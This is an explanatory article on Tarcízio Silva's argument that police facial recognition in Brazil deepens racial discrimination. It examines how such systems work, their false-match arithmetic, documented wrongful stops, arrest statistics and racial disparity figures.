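# Tarcízio Silva's critique of police facial recognition in Brazil and the campaign to ban it

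## Tarcízio Silva and the police systems he criticises

Tarcízio Silva is a Brazilian researcher who studies racial discrimination in digital technology and opposes facial recognition in public places. He argues that police use of it deepens the discrimination Black Brazilians already face from police and courts, and that the software's mistakes are only part of the reason. The term Black Brazilians covers people whom official statistics count as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown), together called *negros*, who make up roughly 56 per cent of the population.

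The systems Silva criticises use live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people passing cameras in public places with those on a stored list. Police in the state of Bahia made Brazil's first arrest using it in March 2019. Six and a half years later, a research centre counted 442 facial recognition projects in the country. Governments present them as a way to catch fugitives, while a campaign of civil-society groups wants them banned.

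### Silva's research and the term "algorithmic racism"

Silva is from Bahia and took his master's degree in communication at the state's federal university. According to the Mozilla Foundation's profile *Meet Tarcizio Silva* (2022), he found very few Black scholars on the university's reading lists. That led him to start Desvelar ("to unveil"), an editorial project for young writers of colour who cover technology.

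His doctoral research at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), in Greater São Paulo, produced the Timeline of Algorithmic Racism, a running record of cases in which digital products treated Black people worse than others. Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo, of the communication-rights group Intervozes, drew on it for a 2019 article in Brasil de Fato. The cases they list include Google Photos tagging pictures of young Black people as gorillas and image-analysis software mistaking Black hair for wigs. Few involve police. Such a record can show that a failure happens and recurs across products, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count the total number of times the products were used.

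Edições Sesc published Silva's book *Racismo algorítmico* in February 2022. The book covers more than facial recognition, and Brasil de Fato's report on the launch also mentioned photo filters and models for granting credit. In *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, an interview in a linguistics journal (Araújo, Kleber Silva and colleagues, 2025), Silva said the manuscript was essentially ready in October 2020. Its Brazilian police cases therefore date mostly from 2018 to early 2020, when few places had facial recognition. He also said the book was too mild about the kinds of reaction people should consider.

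The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made him a fellow in 2021 and placed him with the education charity Ação Educativa. While there, he surveyed 113 Afro-Brazilian technology specialists, whose main complaint was that nobody listens to Black people about technology. During a second fellowship, which Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy* dates to 2023–2025, he worked on Brazilian AI policy. His thesis had also turned to AI policy, and an author's note in Barros and Silva (2023), in *Tecnologias Emergentes*, which he co-edited, gives the thesis topic as anti-racist regulation of AI. The introduction to the December 2025 interview mentions his completed UFABC doctorate and his book, but no current position.

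Silva did not coin the term "algorithmic racism", and names the scholar Syed Mustafa Ali as one of the first to formulate it. His shortest definition, in The Rio Times' *Algorithms*, is "a technologization and automation of structural racism". Structural racism here means racial hierarchy that institutions, media, markets and politics reproduce together, whether or not any individual intends it. His fuller 2020 definition, quoted in Hora (2021), *Ética em IA*, adds that digital technology and automation drive existing discrimination forward and make it harder to identify. By 2025 he was describing algorithmic racism as the ordering of social classification, resources and violence by algorithms along racial lines, at the expense of minority groups. He calls this an additional layer on top of structural racism that makes it more opaque.

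Silva prefers the term "algorithmic racism" to the more common "algorithmic bias", and this shapes his criticism of police systems. Bias suggests a fault in the data or code that an engineer might repair. Silva's term also covers who buys a system, what they want it for and how far people trust it. The news site Rápido no Ar reported in 2023 that he includes the money spent on such projects, because it could have improved Black Brazilians' living conditions. Equal error rates for Black and white faces would refute a charge of biased software but not most of Silva's broader charge, so each part of it needs its own evidence.

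### How live facial recognition works

Faria and Renatha Silva (2023), in *Breves considerações acerca da utilização do reconhecimento facial*, divide the software's work into four stages. The software first finds a face in the camera image and separates it from the background. It then scales and aligns the face so that a tilted head in poor light can be compared with a frontal photograph.

In the third stage, the software turns the face into a string of numbers. Some of these measure things that are easy to picture, such as the distance between the eyes or the texture of the skin. Hora explains that current programs mostly use convolutional neural networks, trained on large sets of example pictures to learn which features distinguish one face from another. In the fourth stage, the software compares the string with those on the watch list, a set of stored faces, usually of people with open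 arrest warrants, and gives each comparison a similarity score.

The system then sends an alert if the score for any face on the list reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the passer-by walks on without knowing about the comparison. A score of 90 per cent does not mean a 90 per cent chance that this is the wanted person, because that chance also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera, which is usually very few.

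Whoever sets the threshold *t* faces a trade-off, because a high value lets wanted people through and a low one produces more false matches, meaning alerts that point to the wrong person. Faria and Renatha Silva think designers should accept misses, because a miss does society less harm than a false match. The number of false alerts also depends on scale. If a watch list holds 10,000 faces and 100,000 people pass the cameras, the software makes a billion comparisons, and an error rate of one in a million would still produce about a thousand false alerts.

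Recognising a face in the street is harder than checking one on a phone. A phone's owner holds it close and looks straight at it, while a person in a carnival crowd is far from the camera and does not know it is there. Pablo Nunes coordinates the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), which produced the national counts. He said in the 2019 *Brasil de Fato* article that a face also changes far more than a fingerprint, since people age, yawn and blink.

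In the last step, a police officer receives the alert and decides whether to act on it. The officer may stop the person for a check on the spot or go on to arrest them.

Facial recognition differs from an older police practice in which officers show a witness photographs of suspects. The witness compares the photographs with their memory of a particular crime they saw, without a score or threshold, whereas live recognition needs no witness. The two are easy to confuse because both send innocent people to jail based on a picture. Hercog and Melo mention two men, Victor Mendes and Leonardo Nascimento, whom police in Rio de Janeiro wrongly arrested in early 2019 over security-camera images, but note that facial recognition was not specifically involved. The practices can also contaminate each other. Faria and Renatha Silva warn that a witness who learns of a software match before making an identification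 may form a false memory of the face.

### The deployments in "Algorithmic Necropolitics"

Silva discusses police systems most fully in the fourth chapter of his book. A Latin American journal republished the chapter in translation as *Necropolítica algorítmica* (Silva, 2023). The title draws on the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "necropolitics", meaning power over who may live and who may die, which Silva applies to automated classification.

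The earliest case is in Bahia, where the state's military police arrested a 19-year-old man after a facial recognition alert on 5 March 2019, during the Salvador Carnival. Two months later the governor, Rui Costa of the Workers' Party, said at an event in China that he was very happy with the initial result. In the chapter, Silva objects that the policing was disproportionate, because a huge apparatus at a street festival in Feira de Santana in April 2019 led police to only 18 warrants.

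In the 2025 interview, Silva also objected to Bahia's programme on political grounds. He said that Brazil's main centre-left party had governed Bahia, the state that led the way, for decades, and that the state's inefficient programme set the precedent for hundreds of projects elsewhere. He mentioned the programme alongside a remark Costa had made years earlier, in which he likened police to a striker in front of goal. Costa was commenting on an operation in which military police killed 12 young people, who according to Silva were unarmed and had surrendered.

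This is in tension with the chapter, which says that surveillance companies rode a wave of far-right politics "from Trump to Bolsonaro". Silva's later view is more convincing. He now speaks of a non-partisan "carceral imagination", borrowing the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's phrase for the habit of designing technology around confinement and control. The 2026 state elections support this view. Freitas (2026), in *Câmeras, IA e repressão unem candidatos dos estados com polícias mais letais*, found candidates of the left, the right and the far right all proposing more security technology.

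Rio de Janeiro does fit the original account. Wilson Witzel, a Bolsonaro ally, made facial recognition a flagship proposal of his campaign for governor, and the state introduced it at the 2019 Carnival with the support of partner companies. Silva objects that the state launched it with pomp but without much preparation or discussion. He sees it as an example of what the data journalist Meredith Broussard calls technochauvinism, the belief that technology is always the solution. Silva writes that the authorities switched the system off in 2020, "supposedly" because of the pandemic. He had reason to doubt that explanation, since according to the headline of the *O Globo* report he cites, the cameras had not worked since the end of 2019, before the pandemic reached Brazil. Witzel was removed from office through impeachment in 2021.

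In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, installed digital advertising panels that counted the people who looked at them and supposedly read their facial expressions. The company presented the panels as an innovation, but a consumer-protection body complained and a court ordered the technology removed.

The panels had no watch list and no part in policing, so they were not live facial recognition in the sense above. Silva includes them because he thinks cities get used to biometric cameras through uses that look helpful or harmless. Transport is his main example. He cites a survey by the Igarapé Institute, a security think tank, in which 44 per cent of reported facial recognition projects by public authorities were in public transport. He argues that the technology came to seem normal in Brazil after transport networks adopted it.

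The dates are compatible with that. São Paulo's public transport had facial recognition cameras from 2017, two years before the first arrest in Salvador. But the 44 per cent figure is a share of projects, not a measure of passengers' attitudes, so it cannot show that people who accepted a camera at the turnstile went on to accept one linked to the police. The ViaQuatro case is slight evidence against the claim, since someone objected and won. A version of the claim about infrastructure rather than attitudes has held up better. By August 2026, a São Paulo police operation described in *O cerco silencioso contra a criminalidade em SP* (Nogueira, 2026) was combining data from highways, the metro and private surveillance, and had led to 15,000 captures. That total is for the combined system, so the captures cannot all be attributed to face matching.

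The other São Paulo case is a police laboratory for facial and fingerprint identification that the state government opened in January 2020. Governor João Doria announced that it "locates the bandit before he commits the crime", using a database of more than 30 million citizens' photographs. Taken literally, this is nonsense, because comparing faces can establish who or where somebody is, but not what they are about to do. The size of the database is a more serious problem. A watch list holds people whom a judge has ordered police to arrest, but this database covers a large part of the state's population, and almost none of them are suspected of a crime.

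Silva's own objection is historical. The laboratory belongs to an institute named after Ricardo Gumbleton Daunt, a fingerprint expert who was himself named after his grandfather, a physician and slave owner. In 1856 the grandfather was among the citizens of Itu who denounced Joaquim Mina, a freed Black healer, to the police for alleged witchcraft and for spreading ideas of insubordination. Silva uses the name to argue that today's biometric policing continues the policing of enslaved people. The name is a striking symbol, but it isn't evidence of how the laboratory treats anyone, and that part of his case has to rest on arrest and prison figures.

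### From a few states to the whole country

Thirty-seven cities in 16 states used facial recognition in some form when Hercog and Melo wrote in 2019. In 2023, CESeC counted at least 195 public-security projects, with some in every state. In September 2025, Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in a presentation, *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, that there were 442 projects, with 87 million people, about two in five Brazilians, potentially under surveillance.

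The number of projects more than doubled in two years, but projects vary in size. In 2023 Goiás led the country with 45 projects and Amazonas followed with 21, while the far more populous state of São Paulo had 12. One of those 12 was Smart Sampa, the state capital's plan for 20,000 cameras. It grew faster than the city learned to protect the data, according to The Brazilian Report's *São Paulo left the keys to surveillance network lying around* (2026). The counts therefore show how many authorities have adopted the technology, not how many faces it scans. Likewise, the 87 million are people the systems could reach.

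The Ministry of Justice and Public Security encouraged the purchases in October 2019 by issuing Ordinance 793, which made video monitoring with facial recognition eligible for money from the National Public Security Fund. The ordinance did not require anyone to buy the systems, and it is hard to say how much of the growth it explains. Brazilian law also did little to prevent the purchases. The country's general data protection act treats biometric data as sensitive but, as Faria and Renatha Silva note, exempts processing for public security and criminal investigation.

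Nunes said in 2023 that the spread followed neither crime statistics nor population. According to his 2025 presentation, some of the money went to towns in Goiás where between 20 and 50 per cent of public-school pupils had no internet access, and to towns in Bahia where, in some cases, sewerage reached fewer than 5 per cent of homes. Silva's criticism has broadened as the technology has spread. In the 2025 interview he described a race to install facial recognition in public space, for access control as well as policing, and said that states governed by the right and the centre-left seem to compete for the worst security policies. He blamed the demand partly on a white managerial middle class which, he said, believes that only Black and poor people will be targeted.

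## How a false match becomes a wrongful arrest

Police in Salvador, Bahia, mistook a teenager for a drug dealer based on an identification from security-camera images. They stopped him inside the metro and took him to a police station. In November 2019 his mother, who stayed anonymous for her own safety, told a Bahia television station that the officers' violence had left him so shaken that he needed several minutes to calm down before he could tell her about it. Afterwards he was afraid to go to school or take the bus. Silva wrote about the case that month in a blog post titled (in translation) "Facial recognition in Bahia: more police errors against Black and poor people", and returned to it in the fourth chapter of his book.

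There he pairs it with the arrest of Robert Williams, a 42-year-old who lived near Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and accused him of robbing a watch shop. They had run a surveillance image through a facial recognition database, which returned his name. Williams kept pointing out that he looked nothing like the man in the footage, but the police held him for 30 hours and he had to pay bail.

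The police identified Williams by searching for a face after the crime, not by using live facial recognition to spot him as he passed a camera. Some searches of this kind have no threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that the software then always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however little they resemble the image. A person has to choose among them. The Detroit case is therefore good evidence of how officers treat a computer's suggestion, but not of how often street cameras misidentify people.

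Silva sees the same process in both cases. An alert or a search result reaches an officer, who trusts it over his own eyes when he meets the suspect. People then hold the technology responsible, talking as if it had decided to stop or identify someone when a person did. Silva calls this one of the greatest dangers of algorithmic racism. He connects it with technochauvinism, which Broussard says often comes with the idea that computers are more objective than people because they work with numbers. An officer who already expects a young Black man to be a criminal has little reason to question a supposedly objective result that confirms this expectation.

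For this to happen often, the software must produce many false matches and officers must fail to notice them.

### What London police did with their alerts

Silva takes his main evidence on both points from London, where the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six for the University of Essex and published their findings in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The system produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them, mostly in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that the system had matched 14 incorrectly and eight correctly.

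Silva correctly reports the resulting error rate as about 63 per cent of those stopped. He is less careful when he writes that lists of more than 2,400 suspects led to only eight arrests. The watch lists held between 306 and 2,401 people, and the longest was used in only one trial. The eight were correct identifications, and may not all have led to arrests. Even with the right numbers, the comparison would be weak because most people on a watch list probably never walked past the cameras. Fussey and Murray caution against judging the system by such totals. In the six trials, the ratio ranged from one alert for every 98 names on the list to one for every 445.

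The London evidence is mixed on whether officers trust the software too much. They overruled it in 38 per cent of cases, so they were not simply obeying it. But when they accepted an alert and managed to check it, they were wrong more often than right. Fussey and Murray call human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable", and also found that officers tended to presume they should intervene, and that some on the street did not wait for the control room to decide. According to Silva, the people wrongly stopped included a 14-year-old Black boy in school clothes.

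Identity checks exposed all 14 mistakes, so London offers good evidence that false matches lead to wrongful stops, but much weaker evidence that officers keep believing the software after seeing someone's documents, as the police in Detroit seem to have done. Twenty-two stops is also a small sample for generalising about any police force, especially one in another country.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when errors are rare

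Fussey and Murray also describe a dispute about how to count errors. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch claimed that 98 per cent of police matches were false, apparently by comparing all alerts with the number of people correctly identified. Other evaluators would divide the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower percentage because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour and rarely send an alert.

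Both figures can be correct for the same system, as an invented example shows. Suppose that cameras at a festival make 1.3 million scans, that 50 wanted people are in the crowd and that the software detects 45 of them. If *f* is the share of scans that produce a false match, the share of alerts that are correct is:

45 / (45 + 1,300,000 × *f*)

With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the police receive 1,300 false alerts along with the 45 correct ones, so only 3 per cent of alerts are correct. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the software handles 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by correctly. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there are 130 false alerts, and 26 per cent of alerts are correct. Because so few people in a crowd are wanted, the software would need a rate of about 1 in 29,000 for half of its alerts to be correct.

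Silva compares 1.3 million face captures at the Feira de Santana festival with 18 warrants, but the headline of the news report he cites gives 33 arrests. The larger number may include people whom police arrested for reasons other than a warrant, but Silva doesn't explain the difference. Police scanned about 72,000 faces for each person they caught if the number is 18, or about 39,000 if it is 33.

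He reasonably treats this as a sign of poor returns, but it does not measure accuracy, because nearly all those scans will have produced no alert. To work out how often the software was wrong, one would need to know how many alerts it sent and how many pointed to the wrong person.

### Racial differences in false matches

Silva's claim that errors affect Black people more is based mostly on the NIST study, in which Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Silva reports that false positives were ten to a hundred times more common for Black, Asian and Native American faces.

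NIST's actual finding is less uniform. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred, but the size of the gap and the ranking of the groups depended on the algorithm and the photographs. The hundredfold differences were between people born in different countries, with the highest rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, Native Americans had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians had elevated ones. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, so the gaps don't seem to be inherent to the faces themselves. Silva also writes that errors for Black people were consistently more prominent "in police systems", but NIST tested algorithms, many of them prototypes, on police photographs, not the systems as police use them.

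The kind of comparison the software makes also matters. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when somebody unlocks a phone. Live facial recognition is a one-to-many search, comparing each passer-by with a whole list. Grother and colleagues found that gaps in one-to-one comparisons usually, but not always, recurred in one-to-many searches. According to NIST's summary, searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, and for some the researchers could detect no gap in false positives. A police force can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully, provided that somebody tests it on the faces it will actually scan.

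The industry replies that false match rates can be very low even when they differ greatly between groups. In an example from the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the rate was 0.1 per cent for Black women and 0.025 per cent for Black men, ten times and two and a half times the rate for white men. However, a rate of 0.1 per cent per passer-by is enough to produce the 1,300 false alerts in the festival example. The ratio also affects who is wrongly flagged. If half the crowd were Black and false matches were ten times as common for Black faces, ten out of every eleven false alerts would point to a Black person.

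Facial recognition software has improved since Silva called these technologies "incredibly inaccurate". *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, published by Biometric Update, covers a 2026 test of the system used by Essex Police in England. The system made one false match in 5,700 searches with a watch list of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. Differences by gender and ethnicity were not statistically significant, and the software detected 94 per cent of the Black men it should have found, compared with 86 per cent of the white men. But when false matches are this rare, only a very large test can rule out a racial gap in them.

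Silva's description is therefore out of date for the best software. But the racial gap has not disappeared, and NIST still tracks how the error rates of one-to-one algorithms vary by age, sex and race on its *FRTE Demographics* page, whose table it last updated in March 2025.

The length of the watch list also greatly affects how many alerts are false. At the festival, the longer English list would give about 228 false alerts, with 16 per cent of all alerts correct. The shorter list would give about 23 false alerts, with 66 per cent of all alerts correct. Bahia's system uses the national register of arrest warrants, which presumably contains far more people than either list.

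### Wrongful stops in Aracaju and Rio

The best-known Brazilian case happened in Aracaju, capital of the north-eastern state of Sergipe. In April 2024 João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, was watching the final of the state football championship when military police took him from the stands. They led him to a room, searched him roughly and made him answer questions to prove who he was. They checked all his documents before telling him that the stadium's facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a fugitive.

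Bastos described on social media what had happened, and the state government suspended the military police's use of the technology. By then, police had reportedly used it to detain more than ten people, according to Alex Rodrigues of the public news agency Agência Brasil. He also reports that CESeC had found 24 cases of failure in Brazil between 2019 and April 2025. The true number is surely higher, because many people who are misidentified don't post about it or speak to a journalist.

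A similar thing happened in Rio de Janeiro on 17 April 2024, when three military police officers walked into a dental clinic and asked for Natan Silva, a 24-year-old logistics assistant. He told the investigative news agency Agência Pública that they looked at his identity card and asked each other whether it was really him. They still held a gun to his back on the stairs, told him there was a warrant for his arrest and put him in a patrol car.

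Eventually they showed him the photograph of the wanted man, who had a head injury and was clearly somebody else. They accepted this after a tense argument. When he asked why they had come for him, they pointed to a camera across from the railway station and said facial recognition had identified him as a criminal.

This case fits Tarcízio Silva's account better than the London trials do, because the officers had doubts and still acted on the match. But the military police told Agência Pública that they had no record of a facial recognition alert in that area on that day. Either the record was incomplete or the officers blamed a camera for a decision they had reached some other way, and nobody could establish who had made the mistake.

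The force also said it has three checks: staff review the video, an officer approaches the person, and police confirm the identity and the warrant at a station. If the last check happens at the station, an innocent person may have to go there before anyone clears them.

In *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), Ferreira, Gomes and two other officers of the same force show how often the checks find a problem. They followed up all 1,312 alerts for fugitives in central Rio during 2024.

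| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police could not find the person | 753 | 57.3% |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% |
| Stop, but no warrant found | 139 | 10.6% |
| Stop of the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Wanted person released under election rules | 8 | 0.6% |

Police stopped 501 people, and 245 of them, or 49 per cent, were not wanted. False matches explain 106 of those stops. In the other 139, the database listed the person as a fugitive but officers found no warrant, so the error may have been in the records rather than the face matching. Agência Pública mentions a woman whom police detained on New Year's Eve because the warrant register was out of date, an error that more accurate face matching would not have prevented.

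Ferreira and colleagues write that officers release a person as soon as they discover a false match. If so, most false matches in Rio end as wrongful stops, and one leads to a wrongful arrest only if the identity check also fails. The software's error rate may be higher than it appears from the table, because an operator checks each match before passing it on. The software's Russian maker, NTechLab, still did well in laboratory tests, ranking nineteenth of about 400 companies in NIST's 2025 results.

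These numbers also help assess a claim in a May 2025 report by CESeC and the Federal Public Defenders' Office, which provides free legal help, that more than half of all police stops prompted by facial recognition were misidentifications. Rodrigues quotes the claim without giving the number of stops behind it. CESeC's 24 cases can't be the basis, because they include only failures. A rate near half is believable for central Rio if the count includes people with no warrant, but that covers only one district, not the whole country.

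### The arrest totals

Governments defend the systems mainly by counting the people they catch. Bahia's system had helped police locate 6,446 people with warrants by October 2026, about 2,000 of them that year, according to Pimenta's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 6,4 mil foragidos na Bahia* (2026). Cândido's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados* (2026) reports over 2,500 arrests in Minas Gerais since 2025. Maranhão's smaller programme helped police make 105 arrests in 2026, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026* (2026).

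This answers part of Silva's criticism. When he was writing, Bahia's cameras had led to only 215 captures in their first two and a half years, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The state now catches that many people in about a month. It has spent heavily to reach that rate, beginning with a 665-million-real contract in 2021 to extend the system to 77 more cities, and its security secretary partly credits the hiring of 11,000 police officers, forensic experts and firefighters.

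An arrest total shows that the system finds wanted people, but it doesn't count the people police stopped by mistake. A state could report the same 2,000 arrests whether it had wrongly stopped 20 people or 20,000. Reports rarely give the number of alerts alongside the number of arrests. Espírito Santo is an exception, where Coutinho (2026), in *Reconhecimento facial já ajudou a prender 40 foragidos de outros estados*, reports 104 alerts in 2026 and 40 arrests of fugitives from other states. Even if both numbers cover the same group, the other 64 alerts could be false matches or correct matches to fugitives who got away.

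Coutinho (2026) reports in *Câmeras já ajudaram a prender 903 no Espírito Santo* that Espírito Santo also uses a 90 per cent criterion, apparently a minimum similarity score. This is not necessarily stricter than the 77 per cent that Rio's military police use, because each manufacturer defines its own scale, and NTechLab considers 77 per cent very high. A threshold is only informative if its false match rate is also published.

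The totals also mix very different cases. Espírito Santo's arrests include 230 people who owed child support (Santoro, 2026, *Câmeras nas ruas e nos ônibus ajudam a identificar 230 devedores*). That would be about a quarter of the state's 903 arrests if the two counts cover the same period. The 2,000th person captured in Bahia in 2026 also owed child support. These warrants are valid, and the families have a claim to the money, but readers who see "fugitives" in a headline may imagine more dangerous people.

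It is even harder to know how many of these people police would have caught without the cameras. Ferreira and colleagues claim that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at capturing fugitives. If that compares arrests per stop, a huge ratio is unsurprising, because officers on an ordinary patrol usually don't know whether the person they stop is wanted.

Their figures for all warrant arrests in central Rio are more useful. Police there made an average of 603 a year from 2016 to 2019, fewer during the pandemic, and 699 in 2024, the first full year with the cameras. Facial recognition accounted for 248 of the 699, yet the total was only 96 above the earlier average. Police might have made some of the 248 arrests anyway, or they may have made fewer arrests by other means because the alerts took up their time.

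## Why he says accurate recognition would still harm Black Brazilians

Silva would object to police facial recognition even if every alert identified the right person. His reason is penal selectivity, the tendency of police and courts to pursue some groups and some offences more than others. He writes that in a country where racist selectivity is the rule, tracking technology can only help to imprison the same groups in larger numbers.

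Police record more of the offences committed by the people and in the neighbourhoods they watch more closely. Those records lead to warrants, which make up the watch list. Cameras then find the people on it faster than patrols could.

An American medical case in Silva's chapter shows how software can harm Black people without any technical error. Hospitals and insurers used software to identify patients who needed extra care, and its developers used past spending to measure how ill each patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the software gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were no sicker. It could have predicted spending perfectly and still directed care to the wrong people. A watch list has a similar flaw if warrants are a poor guide to who has broken the law.

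### What a perfect system would do

Suppose half the residents of a hypothetical city are Black, and 10,000 Black residents and 10,000 others have committed the same offence. Police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, so they detect 700 of the Black offenders and 300 of the others. Judges issue warrants for all 1,000, so the watch list is 70 per cent Black even though the two groups offend at the same rate.

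The city now installs cameras that never make a mistake. If everyone on the list is equally likely to be found, and police catch a tenth of them, they arrest 70 Black people and 30 others. If they catch half, they arrest 350 Black people and 150 others. Black people make up 70 per cent of those arrested either way, but the gap in arrests between the groups grows from 40 people to 200.

The location of the cameras can change the percentage. If *w* is the Black share of the list, and Black people on it are *k* times as likely as the others to be caught, the Black share of arrests is:

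*kw* / (*kw* + 1 − *w*)

If 70 per cent of the people on a list were Black, and cameras were twice as likely to identify them as the others on it, 82 per cent of those arrested would be Black.

The example assumes that the two groups offend equally. If they didn't, a list like this could arise without biased policing, so Silva needs evidence about what police and courts do.

### His evidence on prisons, drugs and police stops

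Silva cites a 2016 government survey in which 64 per cent of prisoners were Black. By 2019 Brazil had 755,274 prisoners, of whom 66.7 per cent were Black, according to Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2021), a research organisation. The share had been 58.4 per cent in 2005. Facial recognition caused almost none of this rise, because police first used it for an arrest in 2019. Prison totals alone also cannot distinguish the effects of biased policing from those of differences in offending, which may result from poverty, for example.

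Drug cases allow a closer comparison of similar offenses. Silva cites an Agência Pública analysis of about 4,000 trafficking sentences in São Paulo. Black people convicted over marijuana had an average of 136.5 grams, while white people had 482.4 grams. A few very large seizures could explain much of that difference.

He also writes that police treated 68.4 per cent of the Black people they stopped with up to 10 grams as dealers, against 18.1 per cent of the white people. This can't be right as worded, because court sentences leave out people whom police stopped and let go. The percentages may instead be each group's share of the cases involving up to 10 grams. That would still be a striking disparity, but it wouldn't show that Black people with that amount are almost four times as likely as white people to be treated as dealers.

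On police stops, Silva relies on a 2014 São Paulo study by the sociologist Jacqueline Sinhoretto and colleagues. They concluded that police single out Black people as suspects and therefore notice more of their offences than those of white people. They also found that 61 per cent of the people police killed were Black. Silva's chapter says this is three times the figure for white people. That only makes sense as a rate per inhabitant, since white people could be up to 39 per cent of the dead.

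Arrests during a 2023 police operation on the São Paulo coast also fell disproportionately on Black people. Public defenders examined 630 arrests and found that 395 of those arrested, nearly 63 per cent, were Black, Brasil de Fato reported. The operation centred on Guarujá, where 52 per cent of residents were Black in the 2010 census. Most of those arrested were caught in the act, so their arrests did not depend on a warrant, and the disparity existed before any watch list was involved.

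### The 90.5 per cent figure

Critics of facial recognition most often quote the statistic that 90.5 per cent of the people arrested through it in 2019 were Black. It comes from the Network of Security Observatories, a group of research organisations that CESeC coordinates. Silva cites it in his chapter, but the English translation uses the word "convicts" for the people arrested. The Portuguese word *presos* covers both people under arrest and people in prison, but the researchers were counting arrests.

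They had to count the arrests themselves because state governments did not answer their requests for contracts and rules. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that they gathered cases from the press and from police forces' own channels in every state. They found 151 arrests between March and October. Bahia had 51.7 per cent of them, Rio de Janeiro 37.1 per cent, Santa Catarina 7.3 per cent and Paraíba 3.3 per cent. Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24 per cent. Ramos, Nunes and Paiva (2019), in *Letalidade da polícia do Rio é 10 vezes maior*, acknowledge that the network's monitoring of violence, which used similar sources, captures only part of what happens.

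The researchers knew the race of only 42 of the 151 people, according to The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*. The widely quoted percentage therefore represents 38 Black people out of 42. The true share among all 151 would be 25 per cent if everyone else was white and 97 per cent if everyone else was Black. The 42 were not a random sample, because they included only cases where a report gave the person's colour or included a picture. If police or newspapers publish pictures of Black suspects more readily, the figure is too high.

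In 2022 Brasil de Fato dropped this qualification and wrote that 90 per cent of the 151 were Black. The Rio Times gives the smaller number correctly but says that all 151 were arrested "without reason", which the other accounts of the study do not support.

The figure also looks less extreme when compared with the population of the states where the arrests were made. Black people are about 56 per cent of Brazilians, but in the 2022 census they were about 80 per cent of residents in Bahia, 58 per cent in Rio, 64 per cent in Paraíba and 23 per cent in Santa Catarina. Weighting each state by its share of the arrests gives a Black population share of about 67 per cent.

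The national prison figure for 2019 is almost the same, but it includes many states with fewer Black residents. If Black people are overrepresented in prison to the same degree in the four states as nationally, they would make up about 75 per cent of a comparable group of prisoners. Even if the 42 had been a random sample, the margin of error would put the true share anywhere from roughly 78 to 96 per cent. The study therefore suggests that Black people were even more overrepresented among those arrested than they are among prisoners, but the evidence is weak.

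The racial breakdown of arrests doesn't show what caused it. A flawless system would produce the same breakdown if 90 per cent of the people on its watch list were Black, or if the list were more mixed but the cameras were in places where Black people spend more time. False matches could also contribute. Separating these explanations would require knowing the racial make-up of the watch list. Bahia's list came from the national register of arrest warrants, which then held about 333,500 people, and warrants often leave the person's colour blank.

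In 2019, Nunes argued that the technology speeds up a system that was already imprisoning Black people. The count of arrests later grew to 184 for 2019, with the Black share still above 90 per cent, and to 509 for 2019–2022, Rápido no Ar reported. Nunes said the focus was on young Black people arrested for non-violent crimes, mainly drug offences. The first 151 cases only partly fit this description, since the average age of those arrested was 35 and robbery, which in Brazilian law involves violence or a threat, was as common as trafficking.

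### Newer figures from São Paulo

São Paulo's city government has published more useful data on Smart Sampa, its camera programme. The *Relatório de Transparência* covers November 2024 to May 2025, and the *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the following six months. Both reports take each person's colour from the warrant.

*Estatisticas Novembro 2025* (2025), from the state's court of justice (TJSP), gives the colour of people ordered into pre-trial detention that year, which allows a rough comparison with the people courts want locked up. Those detainees are only a stand-in for people with open warrants, because many were probably already in custody after being arrested in the act.

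| Group | Colour known | Black share of those known |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Sampa arrests, Nov 2024–May 2025 | 474 of 1,153 | 61% |
| Smart Sampa arrests, May–Nov 2025 | 606 of 1,198 | 58% |
| People ordered into pre-trial detention, São Paulo state, 2025 | 183,672 of 215,224 | 55% |

The court's share was again 55 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to TJSP's *Estatisticas Fevereiro 2026* (2026). Black people make up a little over 40 per cent of the population of both the city and the state.

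This is roughly what we would expect from the invented city. The courts' orders already fall disproportionately on Black people, and the cameras reproduce that disparity, perhaps increasing it slightly. Data on colour is missing for more than half of the Smart Sampa arrests, so complete data could change the result. Still, these numbers support Silva's argument more firmly than the 90.5 per cent figure does, even though the disparity is much smaller.

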